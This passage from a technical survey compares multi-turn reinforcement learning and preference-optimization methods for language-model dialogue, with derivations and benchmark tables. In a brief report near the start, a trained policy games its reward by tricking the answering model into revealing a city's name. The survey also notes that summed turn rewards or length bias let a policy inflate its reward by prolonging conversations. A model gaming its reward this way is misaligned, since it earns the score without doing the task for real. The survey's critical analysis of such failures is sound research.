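Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for scoring whole replies. They derive upper bounds on the error in estimated advantages, and the bound for a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times the bound for a reply-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. For 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors may differ much less. The proof also assumes that the stored conversations cover the replies the current policy would write.

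That assumption is a weak point in practice, because the critic also scores replies that nobody has answered. New conversations can correct its overestimates only if the partner responds sensibly. In Guess My City, the policy learned to trick the answering model into revealing the city's name. Even after the researchers blocked answers containing the name, some games ended in garbled repetitions of "Is the city you are from London", where a person would have stopped playing.

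Every reward in these experiments came from a program, and no people took part. The results show that the algorithm can learn strategies over several turns, such as halving a list of objects, but the experiments didn't test whether it makes an assistant more helpful.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* gives a later comparison at 7 billion parameters, on six negotiations with a simulated partner. Its method keeps the turn-level Q-function but drops temporal-difference learning. In each round, it fits $Q$ to the rewards that the current policy's conversations earned, then uses $Q$ as the reward model for ordinary single-turn training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. The scores below are average rewards on scenarios not used in training, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn. "Myopic GRPO"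 ignores later turns.

| Negotiation | Untrained | Myopic GRPO | ArCHer, RoBERTa critic | ArCHer, 7B critic | Iterative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Campsite supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
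| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

ArCHer with its original critic improved on the untrained model but beat myopic GRPO on only three of the six tasks. Building the critic on the frozen 7B model made ArCHer's results worse. Iterative Policy Optimization did best on five tasks with that critic design, so a turn-level Q-function can be useful. The comparison doesn't establish that temporal-difference learning was at fault, because ArCHer ran in its offline variant and also updated the policy differently.

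### Whether to keep a separate critic

Dropping the critic saves memory. *RC-GRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO uses about half as much memory as PPO because it has no separate value network. ArCHer also has to store delayed copies of its critic. But when GRPO treats a whole conversation as one output, it gives every turn the same advantage, regardless of what each turn contributed. Some later methods estimate credit for single turns without a critic, while others use a critic again.

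Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, went back to using a critic after GRPO training repeatedly collapsed on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They argue that token-level critics work poorly because the state grows by one token within a reply but by a whole block of text between replies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does show conversations in which a critic's token values jump between turns, though these examples were chosen for their pronounced jumps. To address the problem, Turn-PPO estimates one value per turn, using the same amount of compute as token-level PPO. Its critic learns only from the current policy's conversations, whereas ArCHer reuses old ones.

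Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate values at both levels with one critic. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\big)$$

where the bar marks the average over the reply and $\alpha$ sets the weight of differences between tokens. The turn's advantage decides how much credit the reply gets overall, and the second term shifts it among the tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this combination beat either level alone on WebShop and on household tasks in a text game. A critic with only the first two of the model's 28 layers outperformed the full-depth one and cut the median time spent on the critic by 91% and 87%. On these tasks, at least, a critic can be far smaller than the policy.

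The closest test of ArCHer on clarifying questions is in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, which adapted it to a 7B model. A simulated shopper refers to one of several objects, and the assistant can either ask about them or name one. It loses 0.1 points for each question, gains 1 for naming the right object and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. Training started from a model that imitated a program which knew the right object. That model already scored 0.938, and ArCHer lowered the score to 0.918. When two questions were needed, the model asked exactly two 65% of the time after ArCHer training, compared with 89% before, and when it got the number wrong it usually asked only one.

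The same researchers then froze the language model and trained only a critic, which chose at each turn between a drafted question and a drafted answer. This method scored 0.940. It resembles CHAI, which had performed worse than ArCHer in the 2024 experiments. The frozen model already wrote good questions, so the critic only had to learn when to stop asking. The critic also received a running list of the objects still possible, and the shopper always answered accurately.

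## Preferences between whole conversations, 2024

In the ArCHer experiments, a program could check whether the policy had guessed the word or found the right product, but someone has to judge whether a conversation about a cover letter or a family quarrel went well. In single-turn RLHF, people make these judgments by comparing two replies. In 2024, Lang and colleagues proposed comparing two finished conversations instead, and published an algorithm that learns from those comparisons.

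### What a rater sees

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways for crowdworkers to evaluate chatbots. In one, a worker chatted with a bot and chose between two candidate replies at every turn. In another, a worker read two finished conversations, each with a different bot and six messages per speaker, and answered a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Choosing between replies tended to work well when one bot's replies clearly fitted the conversation better, while comparing finished conversations tended to work better when differences emerged only after several turns.

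Someone rating a single reply has to imagine what it will lead to, while someone reading a finished conversation can see what happened. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) gives some evidence that raters struggle to imagine these outcomes. The study used a tree search that took later outcomes into account to rank pairs of replies. Two people then ranked 160 of the pairs for each of two tasks, emotional support and persuasion. Where they disagreed with the search, they had often called the pair a tie. The paper suggests that they could not anticipate how the conversation would develop, but ties would also be common if the choice between the replies made no real difference.

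Finished conversations are also harder to judge because the rater is often not the user and has to infer what the user wanted. Smith and colleagues also cite psychological findings that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of a sequence, so raters may give too little weight to a mistake in the middle.

The users in the two conversations will also have written different things. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) avoided this by sending each of a participant's messages to two models at once, for at least three turns, before asking which model was better. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes part of what a conversation-level label is meant to capture, because the participant can't reply to each model separately. If one model asks which Georgia the participant means and the other writes a list, the same next message can't suit both.

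### How little one label reveals

A choice between two conversations gives at most one bit of information, however long they are. Suppose each conversation has ten turns, and each turn shifts the rater's overall impression by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. One conversation also contains a reply that is worth 1 more than its counterpart. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, so the rater prefers the conversation with the better reply only 59% of the time.

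If each side had just one turn, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{2}$ and the better reply would win 76% of the time. In the ten-turn case, measuring the better reply's effect with the same relative precision takes about eleven times as many labels, and the rater has to read ten times as much for each one. Labeling single replies therefore takes much less work. But if those labels don't reflect a reply's later effects, collecting more of them won't correct the error.

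### Fitting a reward model to transcripts

The training formula is the same as for single replies, with a preferred and a rejected transcript in place of the two responses. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. A model trained on these pairs gets little training in detecting contradictions between turns. Having people compare long conversations would be too expensive, so Li and colleagues generated pairs with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which continued an existing conversation twice, writing both sides. In one version, a hidden prompt altered each user message so that the assistant would give a worse reply. The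 altered messages did not appear in the transcript, and this version became the rejected one.

They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. To test it, they had an assistant draft up to eight replies at each of three turns and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those selected by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs. Gemini had also written the extra training pairs and played the user in the test, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's preferences. The reward model also had to score each reply before the user answered it, so even a model that judged finished conversations perfectly could undervalue a clarifying question.

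### One final score or an average over turns

Another option is to score every turn and combine the scores. *Beyond Single-Turn* writes the general objective as an expected sum, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t u_t\big]$, where $u_t$ is the utility of turn $t$. A single final score is the special case in which every utility except the last is zero. Turn scores give more information per conversation and make credit assignment easier, but only if someone can score a turn correctly without seeing what follows.

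Suppose a rater scores each message out of 5 as it arrives. One assistant asks which Georgia the user means and gets 3, then writes a correct list and gets 5, for an average of 4. Another assistant writes a list for the wrong Georgia, which looks complete and gets 4. The user corrects it, and its second list gets 5. The second assistant averages 4.5, although its user had to read a useless list. Averages can also hide a serious error, since nine turns scored 5 and one scored 1 still average 4.6. If the scores are summed instead and every turn earns a positive score, the assistant can also raise its reward by prolonging the conversation.

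A single final score avoids these problems, but length can still distort it. Smith and colleagues found that comparisons of whole conversations were good at detecting global patterns such as average reply length, which helps distinguish two chatbots. But if the preferred conversations in training data tend to have longer replies, a reward model can predict many of the labels from length alone, and the policy will then learn to write more. The number of turns is also ambiguous, since a conversation may be short because the assistant solved the problem or because the user gave up.

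### How well models judge conversations

In some newer datasets, people judge whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025) has human annotations of both individual turns and whole conversations that mix text and images, and uses them to test whether a model picks the same one of two conversations as people do. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) uses judgments from several language models instead. Its comparison prompt lets a judge answer "Fair" when two dialogues are equally good, so the judge doesn't have to pick one at random.

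Even short conversations are difficult for reward models to score. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several reward models on two-turn conversations, and they did worse on these than on the paper's helpfulness test. Combining several models did not improve reliability on the two-turn test.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 prompted language models as judges. Each test item was a pair of generated conversations about the same document, with a deliberate flaw in one turn of one conversation. The flawed turn had to match the others in tone and length. To get credit, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

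Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the benchmark's rating scale with 1959 points, and gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. These ratings imply that, for a pair whose difficulty is halfway between the two, Gemini would get all three answers right 97% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 3% of the time.

One of the seven flaw types is answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification. The weakest judges chose this label about 15 percentage points less often than it was correct. Since each type accounts for roughly a seventh of the pairs, they hardly ever chose it. A judge could still prefer the better conversation without naming the flaw, but this result suggests that weak models may be unreliable for rewarding clarifying questions.

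The judges also did better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5, which generated the benchmark, ranked second. When Tang and colleagues generated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. A human check of 120 pairs found that 17 were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Some developers still test only the model's first reply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house arena, calibrated on human preferences, that cuts off every conversation after the first user message. A judge then compares the model's reply with a fixed one.

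### When no single score fits

A reward model assumes that every conversation has a score and that people tend to prefer the one with the higher score. Suppose three raters compare lessons taught by lecture, discussion or hands-on activity, and rank them as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Lecture | Activity | Discussion |
| Ben | Discussion | Lecture | Activity |
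| Carla | Activity | Discussion | Lecture |

Each rater's preferences are consistent, but two out of three raters prefer discussion to lecture, two out of three prefer activity to discussion, and two out of three prefer lecture to activity. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the highest-scoring option would still have to score below another.

The scores a reward model learns then depend on which pairs are in its data. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every style the same score. If nobody compared lecture with activity, the Bradley-Terry formula puts discussion $\log 2$ above lecture and activity $\log 2$ above discussion. It predicts that activity beats lecture 80% of the time, but activity actually wins only 33%. A policy trained on this reward would always choose activities and would lose to one that always lectures two times out of three.

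Lang and colleagues therefore drop the score. They use a preference model $P(s \succ s')$, the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation $s$ to $s'$ when both began from the same context. Averaging over the conversations that two policies produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$. The goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

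$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the teaching example, the equilibrium is to choose each style a third of the time. Against an opponent that always lectures, that policy wins half of the comparisons when it lectures, two thirds when it holds a discussion and one third when it runs an activity, which averages to 50%. The same holds against the other two styles, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. But Anna still gets her favourite lesson only a third of the time. A teacher that could find out who was in the room could do better by adapting to each person.

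### Multi-turn preference optimization

Lang and colleagues' algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), looks for this equilibrium by having a policy compete against itself. It includes the usual KL penalty, which ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. To improve individual replies, the algorithm needs a Q-value, but a conversation now has no reward of its own. Lang and colleagues define

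$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h\Big]$$

This is the probability that the conversation will be preferred to one generated by $\pi'$, minus the penalties from turn $h$ onwards. The policy $\pi$ continues from the current point, while $\pi'$ starts a new conversation. A reply is therefore compared with conversations that might never have reached the same point.

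Suppose a student has just called the lesson boring. The teacher can keep lecturing or suggest an activity, and currently does each half the time. Ignoring the penalties, the finished conversation would beat a new one 20% of the time if the teacher keeps lecturing and 45% of the time if it suggests an activity. Both are below half because the lesson started badly. The value of the current state is the average of the two, 0.325, so suggesting an activity has an advantage of 0.125 and should become more likely. Lang and colleagues prove that improvements like this at individual states add up to a higher overall chance of winning for the policy.

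Training starts from the reference policy, and each iteration $t$ then sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}$$

The first two factors keep the new policy near the reference policy and the previous one, and the third raises the probability of replies that help beat the current policy. The step size is $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the first step changes the odds in favour of the activity from 1:1 to about 5:1. If the Q-values stayed the same, the odds would settle at about 12:1. But the Q-values change because the opponent is the same policy and improves too.

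A variant called MTPO-$\tau$ uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy in self-play. Lang and colleagues suspect that this helps by making the two conversations more varied. If the policy nearly always gives the same replies, the conversations will be almost identical and the policy will learn little from comparing them.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the game with the penalty:

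$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\beta^2 (t+1)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of assistant turns, $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the Q-values, and the left side measures the distance between the two policies over whole conversations. The result applies to the latest policy. Some algorithms for games guarantee convergence only for the average of all their past policies, and averaging thousands of language models would be impractical.

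The theorem holds even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But it assumes that the algorithm can compute exact Q-values for every state and reply, and adjust the probability of each reply separately, which is impossible for language. The guarantee is also relative to the preference model the algorithm is given, so if that model misjudges conversations, the algorithm converges to the wrong policy.

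The bound is also loose. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the lowest value the paper's estimate of $B$ allows, it equals $3{,}200{,}000/(t+1)$. The paper also shows that the reference policy is within $1/(2\beta) = 50$ of the equilibrium before any training, so the theorem improves on that guarantee only after about 64,000 exact iterations.

The version for language models is an approximation. The current policy generates two conversations from the same context, and a preference network already trained on recorded pairs compares them. A second network estimates one value per turn, and a policy gradient updates the model. Lang and colleagues left out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. To find out how much the preference network matters, they also trained a version they call multi-turn RLHF, which replaces it with an ordinary reward model for whole conversations.

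### Education Dialogue

For their main experiment, Lang and colleagues had Gemini Ultra write dialogues in which a teacher taught a student about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. Each student had a preferred way of learning, which the teacher did not know, and might become anxious or rude if taught differently. Some teachers blamed the student or gave up. The researchers then fine-tuned two T5 language models on these dialogues, one to play the teacher and the other the student, and used reinforcement learning to improve the teacher.

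Gemini also supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of finished lessons. It was prompted to favor lessons with clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who felt comfortable asking questions. The prompt did not include whether the student had understood the topic, so a higher win rate does not mean that the simulated students learned more.

The two single-turn baselines used pairs of replies to the same history. In the first, Gemini predicted which reply would lead to a better lesson. In the second, the simulator continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and Gemini compared the results. The second method gave no clear benefit. With RLHF training, its teacher won 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher from the first. Lang and colleagues point out that these results depend on the old policy continuing the lesson, so they become misleading as the policy changes.

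The table gives win rates, judged by Gemini Ultra, for the multi-turn methods and the first kind of single-turn baseline. "MTPO" is the MTPO-$\tau$ variant.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against imitation | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against imitation | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO against imitation | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
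| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The paper also gives single-turn RLHF a 6.9% win rate against MTPO at the larger size, which would make MTPO's win rate 93.1% rather than 95.1%, a large lead either way.

The fourth row shows the benefit of whole-conversation feedback alone most clearly, since both methods use reward models. At 770 million parameters, multi-turn RLHF has a lead of only 4.8 percentage points. That is less than the variation between training runs in a separate comparison of the same two methods with another judge, where the win rate had a standard deviation of 6 points. At 3 billion parameters, multi-turn RLHF won 82% of the time. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and part of the change may come from a weak single-turn run, since single-turn RLHF also did worse against imitation at the larger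 size.

The separate comparison, judged by Flan-T5 XL, also shows that a single score per policy can fit preferences badly. Single-turn RLHF beat imitation in 84% of comparisons and multi-turn RLHF in 79%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, multi-turn RLHF should then beat single-turn RLHF about 42% of the time, but it won 60%.

No person judged any of these lessons. Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparison, while Flan-T5 XL judged the other comparison. Lang and colleagues argue that the experiment's real goal was to match Gemini's preferences, so human ratings would have been only an indirect measure of success. That is reasonable for a test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained teacher. The *RankJudge* results are a reason for caution, because judges in that study did better on conversations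 they had generated themselves.

### Selling cars

Lang and colleagues also used the Car Dealer task from *LMRL Gym*, where the sale price is the reward. They used Flan-T5 to extract the price from each finished conversation, then converted prices into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. By design, a single score per conversation explains these preferences, so they cannot be circular.

With direct access to these signals during training, ordinary reinforcement learning on prices averaged a reward of 58.4, and MTPO averaged 57.1 from preferences alone. Lang and colleagues describe the two as equally good, although the difference exceeds the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3. When each method instead learned its judge from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2.

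This last result is surprising because a reward model is exactly the right kind of model for these data. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better to conversations unlike those in its training set. Circular preferences can't explain MTPO's lead here, and may not be the main reason for its lead in Education Dialogue either.

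## Extending direct preference optimization to several turns, 2024–2025

MTPO needs two extra networks and a steady supply of new conversations. DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a set of pairs. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

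This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, times $\beta$ in place of the reward. The substitution works because the best policy under a KL penalty is, as before, the reference policy times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

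The constant is the same for every response to $x$, so it drops out when we subtract one response's reward from another's.

### What changes when a user replies

The obvious extension replaces the two responses with two whole conversations. The probabilities of the user's messages drop out of each ratio, as they did from the policy gradient, so the code adds up the log-ratios of the assistant's tokens and skips the user's. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that this loss is valid only when the other party's replies are predictable.

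Let $Q^*$ and $V^*$ be the Q-value and value under the best policy, with future KL penalties subtracted. At every turn, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} = Q^*(s_h, y_h) - V^*(s_h)$$

On the last turn, $Q^*$ is the reward. On earlier turns, it is the average of $V^*(s_{h+1})$ over the replies the user might send. Adding up the turns gives

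$$r = V^*(s_1) + \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big] \Big)$$

Each term in the last sum compares the user's actual reply with the average reply, so it measures how lucky the assistant was. Subtracting the totals for two conversations with the same opening cancels the starting value $V^*(s_1)$ but leaves these terms in place.

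Suppose a customer with a film plan and a music plan writes "please cancel my subscription". Three quarters of customers who write this mean the film plan. The assistant can cancel the film plan, which earns 4 if right and −4 if wrong. It can also ask which plan the customer means, which always leads to the right cancellation but earns 3 because of the extra message. Guessing therefore earns $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 4 = 2$ on average.

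Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference policy guess half the time and ask half the time. To keep the sums short, assume that training doesn't change the assistant's second reply, so its log-ratio is zero. The starting value is $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^3) = 2.62$, and the rewards break down as follows:

| Conversation | Reward | Starting value | Log-ratio | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 4 | 2.62 | −0.62 | 2 |
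| Wrong guess | −4 | 2.62 | −0.62 | −6 |
| Question | 3 | 2.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

These log-ratios belong to a policy that asks 73% of the time, which multi-turn DPO would not find. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a right guess beats a question in 73% of comparisons and a wrong guess does so in 0.1%, so guesses win 55% overall. The assistant's message is the same whether the guess is right or wrong, so the loss can only fit one log-ratio to both. Training therefore produces a policy that guesses 55% of the time, more often than before. A reward model for whole conversations avoids this error because its input includes the customer's reply, so it can score the two guesses differently.

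The size of the error depends on how closely the labels follow the reward. If a program always prefers the conversation with the higher reward, guesses win 75% of comparisons. If the rewards and $\beta are a tenth as large, so that raters often pick the worse conversation, the trained policy guesses 28% of the time, close to the correct 27%. Luck can also have a larger total effect in longer conversations. Xiong and colleagues give a bound on this total that holds at least 90% of the time. The bound grows with the square root of the number of replies if each reply is equally unpredictable.

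The paper suggests correcting for random replies by estimating the luck terms with a value network and adding them to the loss as a margin. This would bring back a network that DPO was meant to avoid, and the paper leaves the correction for future work.

### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

Xiong and colleagues instead chose a task in which luck plays almost no part. Their models solved mathematics problems in up to six rounds of writing Python code and reading its output. The same code normally gives the same output, so the luck terms are zero.

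Each model was first fine-tuned on 510,000 example solutions. Over three rounds of training, the model wrote 30 solutions to each new problem, and a program paired a solution that reached the correct answer with one that didn't. Multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) trained the model on these pairs using the summed log-ratios. A variant called M-KTO needs no pairs. It labels each solution as desirable or undesirable and compares the solution's summed log-ratio with the policy's average.

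The single-turn baselines used the same kind of data but treated the interpreter's output as text the model had written. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, M-DPO beat single-turn DPO by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on MATH, which is harder. For Gemma 1.1 7B, the scores were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
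| Example solutions only | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Single-turn DPO | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| M-KTO | 82.1% | 49.5% |
| M-DPO | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| M-DPO with a fixed reference policy | 79.9% | 48.0% |

Leaving the interpreter's output out of the loss helped, but replacing the reference policy after each round helped more. The training also seems to have taught the models little that was new, because when Xiong and colleagues allowed more than 16 attempts per problem, the models solved about as many problems before M-DPO as after it.

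### Constraining the states a policy visits

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and reply, instead of changes in its reply probabilities. The best distribution of visits then has a single normalising constant for all states. Conversations of different lengths contain different numbers of these constants, so Shi and colleagues also divide by a measure of length to make them cancel. The resulting loss multiplies the log-ratio of turn $h$ by

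$$w_h = \frac{\gamma^{h-1} - \gamma^H}{1 - \gamma^H}$$

With three turns and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

This doesn't remove the luck, because the formula for the best distribution assumes that the policy can control how often each state occurs, and no assistant can change the fact that a quarter of the customers mean the music plan. In the subscription example, DMPO's loss is identical to M-DPO's, because the first turn has a weight of 1 and the second has a log-ratio of zero. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their best distribution may be unattainable and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

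DMPO was tested on WebShop, on household tasks in a text game, and on ScienceWorld, a text environment for elementary science experiments. Each preference pair consisted of an expert's attempt at a task and an attempt by the model. The closest baseline is ETO, an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to whole attempts. With Llama 2 7B, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO scored 0.698, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar kinds of task, and 0.617 to 0.611 on unfamiliar ones.

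In another test, the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words. DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, several of them very close. A low $\gamma$ worked best here, probably because it gives little weight to the late turns of a failed attempt, where much of this noise occurs. The evidence for DMPO therefore mainly concerns how well it handles noisy data.

### Comparing short segments

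Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) moved from tools to social dialogue in *SDPO*, using SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two speakers with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. They object that comparing whole conversations penalises harmless turns in the failed one, and that the better conversation may have scored higher because of the other speaker, which is the luck problem.

Segment-level DPO starts from conversations in which the model scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal. GPT-4o identifies the turn that went wrong, and the model makes five new attempts from just before it. If the best attempt scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects the segment responsible for the improvement. This segment and one of the same number of turns from the original form a preference pair. The process produced 1,019 pairs, 89% of them with three-turn segments. The loss is the same as M-DPO's, but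 summed only over the segments.

Llama 3.1 8B, first fine-tuned on conversations by GPT-4 Turbo, earned these average goal scores with different partners:

| Training | Copy of itself | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
| Segment-level DPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

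The model's lead over ETO was largest when it talked with a copy of itself, where training had changed both speakers. GPT-4o gave all these scores and had also helped build the training data. The results come from a single test run, and no people took part in the conversations.

It mattered that the preferred and rejected segments were the same length. When the rejected segment had three turns and the preferred one had one, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to normalising constants that did not cancel. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since with more rejected turns than preferred ones, the model can reduce the loss by making all its usual replies less likely.

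They also criticise DMPO for applying its discount twice and for dividing by length without a proof. But their own derivation has a gap. It starts from the same visit frequencies, which would give the turns in a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas their loss weights every turn equally. Xiong and colleagues' derivation does produce equal weights, but only if the partner is predictable and the conversations are compared through to their end.

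Starting both segments from the same history removes luck from earlier turns, but the partner can still reply differently afterwards. How the pairs are selected also affects what the model learns. If this procedure ran on the subscription requests, the failed conversations would all be wrong guesses. In 90% of cases, at least one of the five new attempts would be a right guess and would win. Both sides of the pair would then contain the same assistant message, so the model would learn nothing from it. Nearly all the other winners would be questions, so the model would learn to ask. It would learn this even if 99% of customers meant the film plan, although guessing would then be worth 3.92 and asking only 3.

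### Pairing a question with an answer

*Learning to Clarify* applied DPO to the choice between asking a clarifying question and answering. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations in which people have marked whether each request needs clarification. The recorded reply is the preferred one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that answers if the recorded reply asks, or asks if it answers.

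During training, the model also writes its own reply to each request. If it asks a question when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation. A conversation that ends in a good answer replaces the preferred reply, and one that ends badly replaces the rejected reply. The ordinary DPO loss then updates the model.

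The table shows results for Zephyr 7B after training on 50 conversations about financial tables and text. The first column measures whether the model asked or answered when it should have, averaged over the two actions. The others measure how closely its final answers matched the reference answers. "Ordinary DPO" trained the model to prefer replies by Gemini Ultra to replies by the smaller Gemini Pro.

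| Training | Asking or answering | All final answers | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation hardly affected when the model asked questions, but it clearly improved how the model used the user's answers. This fits ACT's design, in which labels in the data determine whether asking is right, regardless of the simulated outcome. ACT doesn't reward lucky guesses, but it also can't learn that a question isn't worth the user's time. The paper names this reliance on labels as the method's biggest limitation.

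ACT's lead over imitation in choosing when to ask also shrank with more data, falling from 13.2 points to 2.7 with 250 conversations. In writing database queries, ACT trained on 250 conversations got 52.3% right, while imitation of all 14,000 available conversations got 63.1%. On questions about reading passages, ACT gave the best final answers of the trained models, but it wasn't consistently better at choosing when to ask.

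### From tools to people

The methods share most of their loss, so the main practical differences are in the data:

| Method | What it compares | New samples from the model | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-DPO | Correct and incorrect solutions to one problem | In three rounds | Python interpreter |
| M-KTO | Single solutions with a good or bad label | In three rounds | Python interpreter |
| DMPO | An expert's attempt and the model's | Once, for the rejected side | Simulated shop and text games |
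| Segment-level DPO | Equal segments after a shared history | Once, for both sides | GPT-4o or a copy of the model |
| ACT | Asking and answering at the same point | Throughout training | Simulated user |

Training samples from the model itself seem worth generating. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the preferred conversations written by GPT-4 Turbo were better than the model's own, but training on them gave worse results. ACT also did worse without the model's own replies.

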